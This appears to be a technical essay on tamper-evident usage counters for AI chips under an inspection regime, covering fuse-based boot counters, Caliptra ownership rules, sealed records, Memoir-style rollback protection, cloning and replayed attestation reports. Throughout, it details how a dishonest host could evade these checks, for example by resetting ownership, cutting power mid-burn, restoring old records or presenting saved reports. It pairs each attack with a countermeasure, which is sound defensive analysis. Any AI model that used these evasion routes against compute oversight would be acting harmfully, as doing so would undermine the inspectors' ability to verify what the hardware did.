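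Driver 470.05 ran on the host's computer rather than on the chip. It was newer than the drivers it replaced, and according to Smith, no earlier driver for this card had lacked the limiter. A minimum-version check would therefore have let it through. To block it, NVIDIA would have had to publish a later version and get each card to raise its minimum, and a miner could have kept the old minimum by never installing the later version.

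An inspectorate is in a better position because it can keep a chip at site A until the chip's minimum firmware version is above the last flawed release. But it can't do this for chips already in transit when somebody discovers a flaw. If their minimum version still allowed the flawed release, a count of 413 on arrival would prove very little.

The verifier would also need a complete list of signed releases, including ones the manufacturer never meant to publish. Engineers may well want a test build with the boot counter switched off. If they sign it with the production key and give it a current security version, every chip will accept it. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by signing test builds with a separate key that only development chips accept. The verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer that the list was complete, and that trust is harder to justify if the manufacturer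 answers to the same government as the host.

### When the chip changes owner

The departure reading is useful only if nothing can lower the minimum firmware version during the trip. Two industry specifications disagree about whether a change of owner should lower it. Ownership could change often under an agreement that requires owners of small clusters to move their chips into bigger halls, because some might sell the chips instead.

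The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a specification for transferring ownership of a device. Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, who wrote it, treat the minimum version as a setting that belongs to the owner. When ownership changes, the device should return to the manufacturer's baseline. They argue that different owners may want different policies, and that manufacturers can handle repairs more easily if all returned devices are in the same state. The CHIPS Alliance takes the opposite position for Caliptra-based chips, where the new owner inherits the previous owner's minimum. Yet Hillier and Zhang cite Caliptra as an example of how to implement their specification.

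Hillier and Zhang's reasons make sense in ordinary commerce. A company that buys used chips may have tested its systems on version 8 and not want to be bound by a previous owner's minimum of 10. But a reset would give a dishonest host a way around the departure reading. The host could give up ownership of its own chip in transit, which returns the minimum to the baseline, and run an old release. It could then claim the chip again, with the same key and the same minimum as before. Reclaiming the chip is easy because the specification lets whoever first claims an unowned device install their key without anyone else's approval.

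The host might need to do even less under the specification's "volatile" ownership mode, in which the device loses its owner's key whenever power is cut, and the owner supplies the key and the minimum version again at the next start. If a chip is switched off for a journey, only the manufacturer's baseline would apparently restrict its first boot in transit.

A reset does no harm to the usage record if the manufacturer sets the baseline at or above the first release that counts boots correctly, and keeps it there. A chip could also store two minimums, one in fuses that never goes down and one that each owner can set higher. Owners would keep most of the flexibility that Hillier and Zhang want, and the verifier would rely only on the minimum in fuses.

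## Counters built from fuses

Fuses can store a boot count as well as a minimum firmware version, and the host can't lower either number by restoring a copy of memory or loading old firmware. But every increase uses up at least one fuse. A boot count could use up fuses much faster than a minimum version, because a chip in normal use may start every day, while the minimum version might go up a few times a year.

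### What happens inside a fuse

A fuse on a chip is a tiny conducting strip that a strong current changes permanently. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, describe a silicon strip about 1.2 micrometres long, coated with a cobalt compound that conducts well. To program the fuse, or "burn" it, the chip sends up to 10 milliamps through the strip for 200 microseconds. The strip heats up to roughly 850 °C, and the current moves cobalt atoms away from one end and piles them up near the other. This process, called electromigration, is usually unwanted because it wears out the wiring in chips.

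Burning raises the strip's resistance from about 120 ohms to a few million. To read the fuse, the chip applies a voltage and senses how easily current flows. It reads low resistance as 0 and high resistance as 1.

In principle, a reverse current might push the atoms back. But a burned fuse lets so little current through that, according to Kothandaraman and colleagues, reading it can't undo the programming. The same resistance would hinder a deliberate attempt, and the host would also need to reach the circuit inside the chip. Permanence depends on the material, however, and some early nickel-chromium fuses tended to grow back together.

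Fuses have become quicker to burn since then. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) reports a burn time of 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts. Fuse materials have also changed, and *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) describes metal fuses in chips from Intel and TSMC. The 2002 measurements are therefore only a rough guide to the fuses in current AI chips.

A chip can use fuses to count its own boots only because it can burn them itself after it leaves the factory. Earlier fuses needed a laser, but an electronic fuse can be burned on a fully packaged chip in the field, according to IEEE's *eFuse*.

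### Why every step costs a fuse

A chip that counts its boots in unary burns one more fuse at each boot, so with eight fuses it can only count to 8. Eight bits in binary can represent any number from 0 to 255.

| Boots | Ordinary binary | Unary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| 1 | 00000001 | 00000001 |
| 2 | 00000010 | 00000011 |
| 3 | 00000011 | 00000111 |
| 4 | 00000100 | 00001111 |
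| 8 | 00001000 | 11111111 |

Binary counting fails at the second boot. To go from 1 to 2, the last bit has to change from 1 to 0, but a burned fuse can't be reset. The chip can burn the second fuse, but the first stays burned, so the result is 00000011, or 3. If the chip keeps adding one to the value it reads, it gets 7, then 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255. The counter is full after eight boots and has gone through the same patterns as the unary one.

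A counter made of *n* fuses can go up at most *n* times, however its values are encoded. Each new value must differ from the last, which requires burning at least one more fuse.

Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a commercial counter that uses 255 fuses to hold a firmware version that would fit in eight ordinary bits. A boot count of 412 stored this way would take 412 fuses, but only nine bits in flash memory.

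Fuses can hold an ordinary binary number if nobody needs to raise it later. NVIDIA stores one of its own minimum-version fields this way. It burns the field on the production line and software can't program it, so the field couldn't serve as a boot counter.

### Three copies of each bit

Fuses sometimes fail to burn properly, so a counter needs redundancy. Memory designers normally use an error-correcting code, which adds check bits calculated from the data. The simplest check bit keeps the total number of 1s even. After one boot, a unary counter contains one 1, so the check bit has to be 1. After two boots, the check bit would have to return to 0, but a burned fuse can't be reset.

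The CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* rules out error-correcting codes for Caliptra's counters, because the check would probably fail once the chip had burned two bits. OpenTitan is an open security chip whose fuse controller Caliptra also uses. Its *Programmer's Guide* says that software must never write to the same word of fuses twice, because a second write can make the data and check bits disagree and leave the chip useless. Under that rule, each step of a counter would use up a whole 32-bit word, and 128 fuses would last for four boots. A boot counter therefore needs fuses that the manufacturer has set aside without error correction.

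Caliptra's recommended layout stores three copies of each bit instead. A count of 1 becomes 000111 and a count of 2 becomes 111111. The CHIPS Alliance calls the underlying pattern "one-hot". That term usually means that exactly one bit is 1, but here it means that a count of *n* is written as *n* consecutive 1s before each bit is copied.

To read a bit, the chip combines the three copies with OR, so the bit counts as 1 if any copy is 1. The CHIPS Alliance prefers this to a majority vote, which would require two copies to be 1, because a fuse is far more likely to stay at 0 when it should be 1 than to turn into a 1 by itself.

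Suppose each burn fails independently with a probability of 1%. With OR, the chip misses a boot only if all three burns fail, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. With a majority vote, two failures are enough, and the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 300 in a million. OR has the opposite weakness that a single stray 1 adds a boot that never happened. That could cause a false alarm at site B, but a verifier can investigate a false alarm, and it would never find out about a missed boot.

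The calculation covers accidents, not sabotage. If the host disturbs the power supply during a burn, all three copies could fail together.

### Who may burn a fuse, and when

Manufacturers are reluctant to let chips burn fuses in the field. Sampathkumar points out in *Bricking Proof* (2026) that a fault in the circuit that controls the fuses can permanently ruin an expensive chip. On OpenTitan, software burns fuses while the chip is still in a secure facility and only reads them afterwards. For a usage counter, however, the chip has to burn fuses while the host has it.

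Caliptra burns its version fuses in the field, but only from its boot ROM, the permanent start-up code. The CHIPS Alliance set this limit to stop an attacker who has taken over the replaceable firmware from raising the minimum version. Counting boots in the boot ROM would also prevent a firmware downgrade from stopping the count.

The host can also cut the power in the middle of a burn. Caliptra tolerates this because a partly finished burn can never lower the number, and the next boot completes it. The chip works out what remains to be burned from the signed firmware, which still specifies the required minimum.

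A boot counter has no such target. If the power fails before any fuse burns, the next boot finds the old count and adds one, so two boots are counted as one. As with a count in flash, this does no harm if the chip saves and checks the new value before doing any work. The wait would be well under a millisecond.

A burn that the host interrupts partway is harder to handle. Kothandaraman and colleagues found that a current that flows for longer moves more material and leaves a higher resistance, so a shortened pulse might produce a fuse that sometimes reads as 1 and sometimes as 0. A cautious design could require at least two copies to read as 1 straight after the burn, and repeat the burn if they don't. At later readings, it would still count a 1 from any single copy.

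### How long 128 fuses last

The recommended layout gives Caliptra's firmware version 128 steps, which take 384 fuses because each step is stored in three copies. That is plenty for a version number, but a boot counter of the same size would run out after 128 days at one boot a day, or in about two hours if a faulty board restarted the chip every minute.

The chip could use fewer fuses by counting only cold resets, which follow a loss of power, and ignoring warm resets, which happen while the power stays on. Caliptra already treats the two differently. A chip in transit is supposed to be off, so the host would need a cold reset to use it, and the counter would record that reset.

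A fuse counter would take up so little of a new chip that area is not the main obstacle. The 2007 fuse memory needed 6.2 square micrometres per cell. Counting daily boots for five years would take 1,825 steps, or 5,475 fuses with three copies of each. These would cover about 0.03 square millimetres, while a large AI chip measures several hundred square millimetres. But nobody can add fuses to an existing chip, so a verifier has to rely on those the manufacturer left unused.

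The CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* shows how a designer can work with a small number of fuses. Caliptra records changes of ownership by burning one fuse when an owner locks the chip and another when the owner releases it. The recommended minimum of 64 fuses allows 32 such cycles, and the default of 256 allows 128. Because only these changes burn fuses, daily use does not reduce the number left.

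### Counting only in transit

A boot counter could save fuses in the same way. The inspectorate has other ways to check what a chip does at a monitored site, so the count matters only between sites. The chip could have a transit mode and burn fuses to count boots only when that mode is on. The design that follows is illustrative.

The chip could count every boot by default and stop counting only if it finds a signed release from the verifier that names this chip and the exact current count. The mode can't depend on an ordinary setting in flash memory, because the host could roll that setting back.

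Say the counter stands at 20 and the chip holds a release for 20. It can start every day at site A without burning anything. Then:

1. At departure, the verifier has the chip burn one fuse. The count becomes 21, the release for 20 no longer matches, and transit mode is on. The verifier writes down 21 and watches the power go off.
2. Every cold boot after that burns another fuse, because the chip has no release for 21 or any higher number.
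3. At site B, the arrival boot takes the count to 22. The verifier accepts this and issues a release for 22, which ends transit mode.

If the host boots the chip six times on the way to site B, the count there is 28. Restoring the old release doesn't help, because it specifies a count of 20 and the fuses are already past that.

A legitimate journey uses two fuses, so a 128-step counter lasts for 64 journeys. Few chips will move that many times. The chip would also have to check the verifier's signature before starting its main firmware, so the manufacturer has to build the check into boot ROM. If the host loses its release, the chip will go back to burning a fuse at every cold boot until the verifier supplies another copy.

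Running out of fuses is a bigger danger for a boot counter than for a minimum version. When Caliptra's version fuses are full, the chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum. A full boot counter would show 128 both at departure and on arrival, however many times the chip had started in between. Before the chip leaves, the verifier should check that enough fuses remain, and a chip in transit mode should not start if it has none left.

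### Sensors for recycled chips

Researchers have proposed permanent usage counters before, mainly to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014), in *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, describe a sensor that counts ticks of the chip's clock, or switching in selected circuits, and records the usage time in antifuses. Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts with a high resistance, and a high voltage permanently creates a conducting path through it. They say the stored time can reveal even a very short period of use.

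*Schmitt-Trigger-based Recycling Sensor* (2015), a paper from the University of South Florida, points out that the precision of an antifuse sensor depends on the size of its memory. *Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2019) criticises these sensors for taking up a lot of chip area, especially when they have to measure finely. Recording five years of running time at one cell per hour takes 43,800 cells, which would cover roughly 0.27 square millimetres at the cell size of the 2007 fuse memory. Using one cell per minute would take 2.6 million cells and about 16 square millimetres.

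Kim and colleagues also object that the sensor logs the same usage at any temperature, although heat strongly affects how fast a chip ages. This matters to someone buying a second-hand chip, but not to an inspectorate that only wants to establish whether the chip ran.

A sensor that measures running time by burning fuses could miss use between burns. If it burned one cell for each full hour and kept the minutes in working memory, a host could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power and leave no record. A counter that burns a fuse at the start of each boot doesn't have this gap. Designers could combine the two, burning one fuse per boot and another for each full day of running, to estimate roughly how long a hidden session lasted.

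Another kind of sensor measures wear directly, so there is no stored usage count for the host to roll back. Kim and colleagues use a ring oscillator, a small circuit that slows down as its transistors age, and compare its speed with a value measured at the factory. In their simulations with ordinary manufacturing variation, this distinguished every chip with three months of use from new ones. With larger variation, the two groups overlapped. A hidden run of two or three weeks would be much harder to detect, and according to the 2015 paper, sensors of this type miss a few hours or days of use.

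### When the count fails to rise

A host that can't clear a fuse can still try to stop the chip from burning it. Burning takes a much stronger current than reading. If that current comes through a separate connection on the board, the host might be able to prevent burning while the chip otherwise works normally. According to Kim and colleagues, antifuse memories usually generate their programming voltage on the chip itself. That would give the host one less connection to interfere with.

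A burn can also fail even if no one sabotages the power supply. The CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* describes a write command that fails if it would turn a 1 back into a 0, but has no effect if the fuses already hold the requested value. If the firmware misread the count and tried to burn a fuse that was already burned, the count would not change, and the command might well report success. The controller can also lock a group of fuses against further writing, which protects a key but would stop a counter from advancing.

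The remedy is to read the fuses before and after the burn and continue only if the count has gone up. Caliptra does this for at least one of its minimum versions. The values must be read from the fuses themselves, because chips often keep a copy in faster memory. The Nintendo Switch, a games console that its maker has to protect against users, has a cache of fuse values separate from the registers that program the fuses, according to *Fuses*, a page on the hobbyist wiki Switchbrew. In Caliptra, writes to some groups of fuses take effect only after the next reset.

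If the count hasn't gone up, the chip should stop. OpenTitan has a similarly strict rule for its fuse controller. If the controller signals an error but every error code indicates no error, software should treat the error as fatal and shut the system down. On an AI chip, such a rule means that a defective fuse circuit can disable a $30,000 processor. A manufacturer could limit this risk by applying the rule only in transit mode.

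Reading the fuse back doesn't help if the host makes the chip skip the whole routine, since the same code burns the fuse and checks the result. The host might do this by disturbing the voltage at the right moment, or through a flaw in the start-up code like the one Shen and Qin exploited on AMD's processors. A separate circuit could keep the main processor switched off until the counter has risen, so that the host would have to defeat both the processor and the circuit.

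Some designs also skip checks on purpose. Caliptra can enforce a separate minimum version for each of a chip's other components, but according to the CHIPS Alliance, it skips this check if the firmware contains no list of minimums or if a component has no fuses assigned to it. The second exception lets manufacturers add components without preventing the chip from starting. This is sensible for compatibility, but a usage counter should instead count whenever something is missing. Microchip's *Device Fuse Integrity Check* describes a check that runs at every reset and needs no user configuration, which is closer to what a verifier would want.

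Burning a single fuse turns off Caliptra's version check and stops the chip from burning more version fuses, even though the minimum version itself may occupy 384 fuses. The CHIPS Alliance keeps this fuse for compatibility with existing designs and says that boot ROM should add checks to prevent its use on production chips. The start-up fingerprint would still reveal the change on arrival, and under the CHIPS Alliance's design the chip records the minimum version there as 0 when the protection is off.

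A boot counter would be safer if burning its fuse turned the counting on rather than off. The manufacturer could leave the fuse unburned during testing and burn it before the chip leaves the factory. The host would then have to restore a burned fuse to switch the counter off.

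## Tying a large usage record to a small counter

A fuse counter can show that somebody started a chip six times while it was in transit. A verifier might also want to know how long each session lasted, which firmware ran, and how much power the chip drew. That record could take thousands of bytes, far more than the chip can spare in fuses. With a sealed record, the chip keeps the data in ordinary flash, where the host can rewrite it, and uses a small protected counter to recognise the latest version.

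### How the seal works

Suppose the root of trust holds a secret key *K* and a protected counter whose current value is *C*. To save a record *R*, it writes three things to flash: the record, a counter value *c*, and a tag

*t* = MAC(*K*, *R* ‖ *c*).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short number that only a holder of *K* can calculate. The symbol ‖ means that the chip joins the two pieces of data end to end. When the chip next loads the record, it accepts it only if

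*t* = MAC(*K*, *R* ‖ *c*) and *c* = *C*.

The first condition stops the host from altering the record, and the second stops it from restoring an old one.

For example, the record at site A might list 412 boots and 9,300 running hours while the counter stands at 57. The counter doesn't have to match the boot count, because it only numbers the versions of the record. The host copies the flash and then boots the chip six times. Each boot adds an entry and raises the counter, so the record now lists 418 boots and the counter stands at 63. The host then puts its old copy back. The tag on the copy is correct, but *c* is 57 and *C* is 63, so the chip rejects it. The host could change the 57 in flash to 63, but the tag covers that number too and would no longer match.

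One counter step protects a record of any size. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* describes several systems for cloud software that do this by combining the fingerprints of all their stored data into one and sealing the result with a counter value. Keyfort, the design for small connected devices in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, also puts a counter value in its sealed data. Its protection of stored state slows programs by less than 1.5%.

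The counter can't protect changes that the chip makes between steps. If the chip raises the counter once per boot but saves its running hours every hour, all the saves in a session carry the same counter value. The host could run the chip for three weeks and then restore the copy from the first hour. The verifier would see that a session took place, but the session would appear to have lasted an hour. Also raising the counter once a day would limit the hidden running time to about a day per session, and a three-week run would then use about 21 extra steps.

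### When the power fails halfway

To save a sealed record, the chip has to raise the counter and write to flash. It can't do both at the same instant, and the host can cut the power in between.

Suppose the chip raises the counter to 58 before it writes the matching record to flash. If the power fails in between, the flash still holds the record for 57, and no record for 58 exists anywhere. The chip will reject the old record at every later start. Parno and colleagues call a plain counter fragile because one badly timed crash makes the protected software unusable. The verifier also couldn't tell an honest owner's power cut from a host's restored copy, because both would leave the chip in the same state.

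If the chip accepted a record one step behind its counter, the host could discard every second entry. It would boot the chip, restore the previous record, boot again and keep the new record, so six boots would appear as three.

Now suppose the chip writes the record first. If it overwrites the record for 57 with one for 58 and the power fails before the counter rises, the chip is locked out again. It can avoid this by keeping the old record in a second slot until the counter has gone up. But the host can then cut the power just before the counter rises, and the chip will continue from the old record when it next starts.

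As with a plain boot count, the chip therefore has to save first and work last:

1. Load the record for the current counter value, say 57, and check its tag.
2. Write the new record, sealed for 58, into the spare slot and read it back.
3. Raise the counter to 58 and confirm that it has gone up.
4. Start the work.

The old record stays valid if the power fails before the counter rises, and the new one is valid if it fails afterwards. The host can still undo any number of saves by cutting the power early, but it gains no computing by doing so. The chip should also record running time in advance, adding each day to the record before running for that day. Otherwise the host could keep each day off the record by cutting the power just before the day ended. An honest owner whose power fails would then have up to a day too much on the record, which hardly matters.

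A subtler attack uses two records with the same counter value. The host can interrupt the chip after it has written one record for 58, copy that record, and restart the chip so that it writes a different record for 58. Suppose the first lists firmware version 10 and the second lists version 7, which has a flaw the host can exploit. The host lets the chip finish saving the second record, runs version 7, and then puts the first record back. The chip accepts it because its tag is correct and its counter value is 58. The counter can't show which of two records for the same step was the real one. A plain boot count doesn't have this problem, because 412 can only be followed by 413.

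### Repeating the interrupted step

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built in 2011, closes this gap by replacing the counter with a fingerprint of everything the software has been asked to do. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th request, the fingerprint starts at *h*₀ = 0 and grows by the rule

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ).

Memoir keeps the latest fingerprint in protected memory. It takes up only 20 bytes, however long the history is.

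Before each request, ordinary software saves the request and the current record to disk. Memoir then updates the protected fingerprint, and then carries out the request. If the power fails before the new record reaches the disk, the software presents the old record and the last request. Memoir calculates the fingerprint that applying the request to that record would produce. If it matches the protected one, Memoir carries out the request again.

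Repeating the request is safe because the protected software has to be deterministic, meaning the same record and request always give the same result. On an AI chip, the request might be "add one boot under firmware version 7". After a power cut, the host could have the chip repeat that request to get the same new record. The host couldn't substitute "add one boot under version 10", because the fingerprint would be different.

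The fingerprint has to change before the work begins, as Apple's passcode counter does. Otherwise, as Parno and colleagues point out, an attacker who knew that a wrong password takes longer to check could cut the power once the check ran longer than a correct password would take, before the wrong guess was recorded.

Parno and colleagues measured the delay on a desktop computer with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. Launching the protected software took about 50 milliseconds per request, and encrypting and authenticating the record added 7 milliseconds. Rollback protection added another 76 milliseconds, 43 to write the request to disk and 33 to update the TPM's memory. That delay would be a serious problem for a busy database but negligible for a chip that starts once a day.

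Wear is a bigger concern, because the TPM's protected memory should survive about 100,000 writes. Writing to it every second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. At one write per hour it would last about 11 years, and at one per day more than 270 years.

A second version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice per boot, which makes each request 17 milliseconds faster. Between those writes, it keeps part of the fingerprint in a TPM register that loses its contents at a restart, so a routine has to save the fingerprint before every shutdown. This requires a backup power supply that warns of power failures. If someone cuts the power without warning, Memoir detects the inconsistency and refuses the record. This is safe but works poorly for a chip in transit, because the host controls the power and could blame every missing record on a failed supply.

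Memoir also can't store its fingerprint in fuses. Each new fingerprint is 160 bits that bear no resemblance to the last, so every update would need a new set of 160 fuses. Caliptra's recommended layout sets aside 384 fuses for a version number, which is enough for only two fingerprints.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) reduced the protected write to a single changed bit per update. This is the minimum, because if nothing in protected memory changed, the chip could not distinguish the old record from the new one. Ordinary binary counting often changes several bits at once, as when 0111 becomes 1000. A Gray code avoids this by ordering binary numbers so that each differs from the next by one bit, as in 00, 01, 11, 10. Its bits must change from 0 to 1 and back, so the memory must be rewritable. A unary fuse counter reaches the same minimum by burning one fuse per step.

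Ariadne also allows for crashes. Once the protected software has accepted an input, it must continue with that input or not advance at all, and a power failure must never leave it permanently stuck. Strackx and Piessens had in mind cheap devices whose memory wears out quickly. A chip with only a few spare fuses has a similar problem.

### Protected blocks in flash storage

Some flash components contain a replay-protected memory block, a small area that resists rollback without fuses. The block is a standard part of eMMC and UFS storage, which are common in phones and cars. Keyfort uses one to record the latest version of each program, so that nobody can reinstall an older version after a restart.

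The processor and the storage component share a secret key, which the manufacturer normally installs once. The component keeps a write counter. To change the block, the processor sends the new data with the current counter value and an authentication code that covers both. The component checks the code and the counter value, stores the data and raises the counter. If the host records this command and sends it again later, the component rejects it because the counter value is out of date.

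For reads, the processor instead sends a nonce, which the component includes in an authenticated reply, so the host can't replay an earlier reply. The write counter has 32 bits, enough for more than four billion writes, so the flash would wear out long before the counter reached its limit.

In 2020 the storage manufacturer Western Digital disclosed a weakness in this protocol. An attacker who controlled the connection between the processor and the storage component could make the processor treat a successful write as a failure, or register the wrong data as the block's contents. The attacker didn't need the key, only control over which genuine messages arrived and when. A host has that control over any storage component on its own board. An AI chip could reduce the risk by reading the block back with a new nonce after every write, and stopping work if the contents were wrong.

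The shared key protects messages between the two components, but not the flash memory cells behind the storage component's controller. A host that could reach those cells directly might be able to restore their earlier contents. It could also try replacing the whole component with a blank one. If the chip's firmware automatically installed a key in any blank component, the usage record would start again from nothing. After leaving the factory, the chip should therefore treat a blank component as a fault.

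### Putting the counter into the key

Caliptra uses fuses to protect a larger record in ordinary flash, though the record holds the public keys of the device's current owner rather than usage data. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, companies want to resell used servers, and burning the owner's key into fuses would permanently tie each device to its first owner. Caliptra instead burns one fuse each time the ownership state changes and leaves the keys in flash.

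The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* gives the construction. If *n* is the number of burned fuses, the chip calculates a key from *n* and a secret that is unique to its silicon:

*K*ₙ = KDF(*K*_root, *n*).

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into many unrelated keys. The chip then seals the record with the tag HMAC-SHA-512(*K*ₙ, *R*), a standard type of authentication code.

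The key depends on the fuse count, so the chip doesn't need to store a counter value beside the record and compare it with the fuses. If the host restores a record from when 57 fuses were burned, and the count is now 63, the chip calculates *K*₆₃ and gets a tag that doesn't match the record's. A record from another chip fails as well, because that chip has a different root secret.

This design also handles power failures while a device is being locked or released. The device is locked to an owner when the number of burned fuses is odd, and unlocked when it is even. When an owner locks a device with *n* burned fuses, the chip seals the new record with the key for *n* + 1 and writes it to flash. After a restart, the start-up code checks the record before burning the next fuse. If the power fails before the burn, the device is still unlocked and the owner can start again. If it fails afterwards,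 a valid record is already in flash. To release the device, the chip burns the next fuse before erasing the record, so a power failure between the two steps leaves only a record that the chip will ignore.

A usage record could work in the same way, except that an AI chip, unlike an unlocked Caliptra device, always has an earlier record to preserve. The chip would have to keep that record until the fuse for the new one had burned.

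Caliptra's default array of 256 ownership fuses would allow 256 updates if a designer ignored whether the count was odd or even. If the chip had to stay locked throughout, each update would use two fuses, so the array would last for 128 updates. That should be enough if the chip updated its record only in transit. The CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* includes a command that burns two fuses to move to a new key without changing the lock state.

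#### When the record is missing

The host can always erase the flash, so designers have to decide how the chip responds. A locked Caliptra device that finds no valid record enters a recovery mode instead of starting normally. The CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* describes two ways to leave this mode.

The owner can supply a backup of the record, which the chip accepts only if its tag matches the current fuse count. Allowing backups would be harmless for a usage record whose updates follow the four steps above, because the chip would reject an outdated backup like any other old copy. It would also help an honest owner whose flash had worn out.

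The other way is an override by the manufacturer. The chip sends a random number, the manufacturer signs it, and the chip burns a fuse and writes an empty record. Applied to usage records, this would let the manufacturer erase a chip's history on the host's behalf. The extra burned fuse would show that something had happened if the verifier had noted the fuse count at departure. But the verifier couldn't tell whether the reason was a damaged flash component or the owner's wish to hide three weeks of computing.

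Hillier and Zhang suggest that manufacturers could let owners switch off the override when they lock a device. But an owner who then lost the unlocking key would have a device that nobody could repair. An inspectorate might prefer to leave recovery available but require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's.

The scheme depends on the root secret and the fuses. The CHIPS Alliance excludes from its threat model physical attacks on the fuses, theft of the root secret, and attacks that infer keys from side effects such as power consumption. In Caliptra versions 2.0 and 2.1, it also lets each chip designer decide how to form the root secret. If a designer gave every chip in a production run the same secret, the host could move records between those chips.

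### Witnesses on other machines

Cloud providers often can't rely on a local counter. According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, early versions of Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs on a processor, included trusted counters, but most recent trusted execution environments don't. Several systems therefore use other machines to keep track of the latest state.

ROTE, published in 2017, has a group of processors keep counters for one another. When a program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the group, and after a restart it asks the group for the latest value. An attacker would have to reset every machine in the group to succeed. The designers reported that this method was considerably faster than keeping the counter in a machine's own protected memory.

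Nimble, a later system, offers rollback protection as a separate service, but programmers have to change each application so that it marks which updates matter. Chu and colleagues designed Rollbaccine to avoid such changes. It copies data to other machines whenever an unmodified program writes to its disk. It waits for the copy to finish only when the program requests an immediate save, and sends everything else in the background.

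In most of its designers' tests, which included a database and a large file-storage system, Rollbaccine reduced speed by at most 19%. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly needs data saved immediately, where throughput fell by 71% and each operation took 2.7 times as long. On workloads with many writes, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble. Rollbaccine's own designers made that comparison, on the kind of work that suits Nimble least, so it is weak evidence of how Nimble would perform with a record that changes once a day.

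None of this helps while a chip is disconnected, for example in a shipping crate. Suppose a remote witness stored a boot count of 412 when the chip left site A. The host disconnects the chip from the network, boots it six times, restores the old record and reconnects it. The restored record also shows 412, which matches the witness's stored count, so the witness accepts the old record as current.

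A chip could stay disabled until a witness had acknowledged each new count. But it would then need a connection every time it started, and the acknowledgement would amount to a licence like the ones in Petrie's designs. The witness would also have to be outside the host's control, because a government that owned the data centre could reset every machine in a group like ROTE's.

When a chip travels offline, only the verifier can check it from outside, and only at the two ends of the trip. At site A, the verifier can note the counter value and a fingerprint of the usage record. At site B, it can check that the counter has risen by exactly the number of steps the arrival boot requires, and that the only change to the record is the addition of the matching entry.

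### Two copies running at once

A counter can also fail when an attacker runs two copies of the same protected program. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX-based designs in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14, about 20%, open to this attack. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe against ordinary rollback.

Briongos and colleagues worked mostly from each project's published description, judging whether a clone would gain the attacker anything useful. They left out another 55 projects that lacked proper documentation. Databases did worst, with 9 of 14 vulnerable.

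Cloning gets around a counter because the program normally compares the counter with its record only when it loads the record. Suppose a chip ran its usage recorder as an ordinary protected program, and the host started two copies while the count was 412. Both load the genuine latest record and pass the check. The host uses the first copy for six sessions, which raise the count to 418 and the protected counter from 57 to 63. The second copy stays in working memory with a count of 412. If the host now tells it to save, and it simply takes the next counter value, it will seal its outdated record with the value 64. The host then has a newly sealed record with the old contents and doesn't need to restore an earlier one.

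SGX doesn't prevent this, because it gives every copy of a program on the same processor the same storage key and can't tell the copies apart. One of the 72 designs, a blockchain system called Proof of Luck, avoids clones by claiming all of the machine's counters when it starts, which leaves none for other programs. Keyfort limits how many copies of a program may run, with a default limit of one. In earlier work, Briongos and colleagues built a tool that detects when another copy is competing for the same part of the processor's fast memory.

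A usage recorder on an AI chip could avoid the problem more simply. The root of trust would run a single recorder for the whole chip, even if the chip can divide itself among several users. Before each save, the recorder would also check that the protected counter still had the value from its own last save. In the example, the second copy would stop because the counter would be at 63 instead of 57.

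Cloning one chip's recorder onto another chip is much harder. SGX storage keys depend on the processor as well as the program, so a record sealed on one machine cannot be unsealed on another. The same is true of an AI chip with its own root secret. To clone the whole chip, the host would need a second chip with the same secret, which would require either the host to extract the secret from the first chip or the manufacturer to have given both chips the same one.

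A pair of such twins would defeat every counter described so far. The host could run one for three weeks and deliver the other, which had stayed switched off. The delivered chip would boot once and correctly report 413. The host would not have restored either chip's memory, downgraded its firmware or disturbed its fuses. The verifier might notice if both twins answered at the same time, or if it had recorded some physical feature of the chip at site A that the twin lacked.

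## Replayed attestation reports and the use of nonces

A protected counter keeps the true count inside the chip, but the verifier sees only a signed report, which reaches it over the host's cables and often through the host's software. If the host can present a three-week-old report as current, the verifier gets an old count, even if the chip's fuses hold the correct one.

The standard defence is a challenge and response:

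1. The verifier picks a random number *N*, the nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs *N* together with its identity *ID*, the fingerprints of its firmware *F*, its minimum firmware version *m* and its counter *c*.
3. The verifier checks the signature, checks the certificates that link the chip's key to the manufacturer, and compares the *N* in the report with the number it sent.

In symbols, if *SK* is the chip's secret signing key, the chip returns these values with the signature

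*σ* = Sign(*SK*, *N* ‖ *ID* ‖ *F* ‖ *m* ‖ *c*).

One signature has to cover all five values. If the chip signed the nonce in one message and the count in another, the host could pair a new nonce with an old count. The chip must also not sign reports that the host has written, or the host could fill in 413 itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard for TPMs, prevents this by starting every report the TPM generates with a fixed value. A key reserved for reports can't be used to sign outside data that begins with that value.

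### A report saved on the first evening

Suppose the verifier doesn't send a nonce. A chip leaves site A on 1 March with a count of 412. That evening the host boots it once and saves a signed report showing a count of 413. After more hidden boots, the chip reaches site B on 22 March with a true count of 419, but the host presents the saved report from 1 March.

The old report passes because its signature is valid, its identity and firmware are correct, and its count is exactly 413. The chip has worked properly throughout, and nobody has tampered with its fuse counter.

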